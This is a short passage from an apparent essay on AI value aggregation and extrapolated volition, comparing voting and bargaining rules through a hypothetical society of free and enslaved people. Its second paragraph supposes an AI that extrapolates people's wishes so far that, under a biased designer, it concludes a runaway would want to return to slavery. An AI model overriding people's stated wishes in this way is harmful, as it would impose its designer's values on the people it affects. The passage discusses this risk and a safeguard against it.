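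How much agreement the enslaved would need from free people depends on the rule. Under majority rule, 38 of the 87 free people would have to turn against slavery. Under the utilitarian sum, if each enslaved person loses five units, slavery would be rejected once 23 free people stopped gaining anything from it. Under unanimity, all 87 would have to give up their support. If the delegates bargain under a random ballot, even one remaining person who wants to do something terrible to the others can extract concessions.

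Extrapolation could also harm the enslaved. Yudkowsky thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. He was willing to let an AI go further. An AI that extrapolates far enough to turn a slaveholder's wishes into an abolitionist's could also conclude, if its designer shared Cartwright's views, that a runaway would want to go back once he was cured. A designer could guard against this by letting extrapolation cancel an adult's wish to control other people, but never an adult's refusal to be owned.
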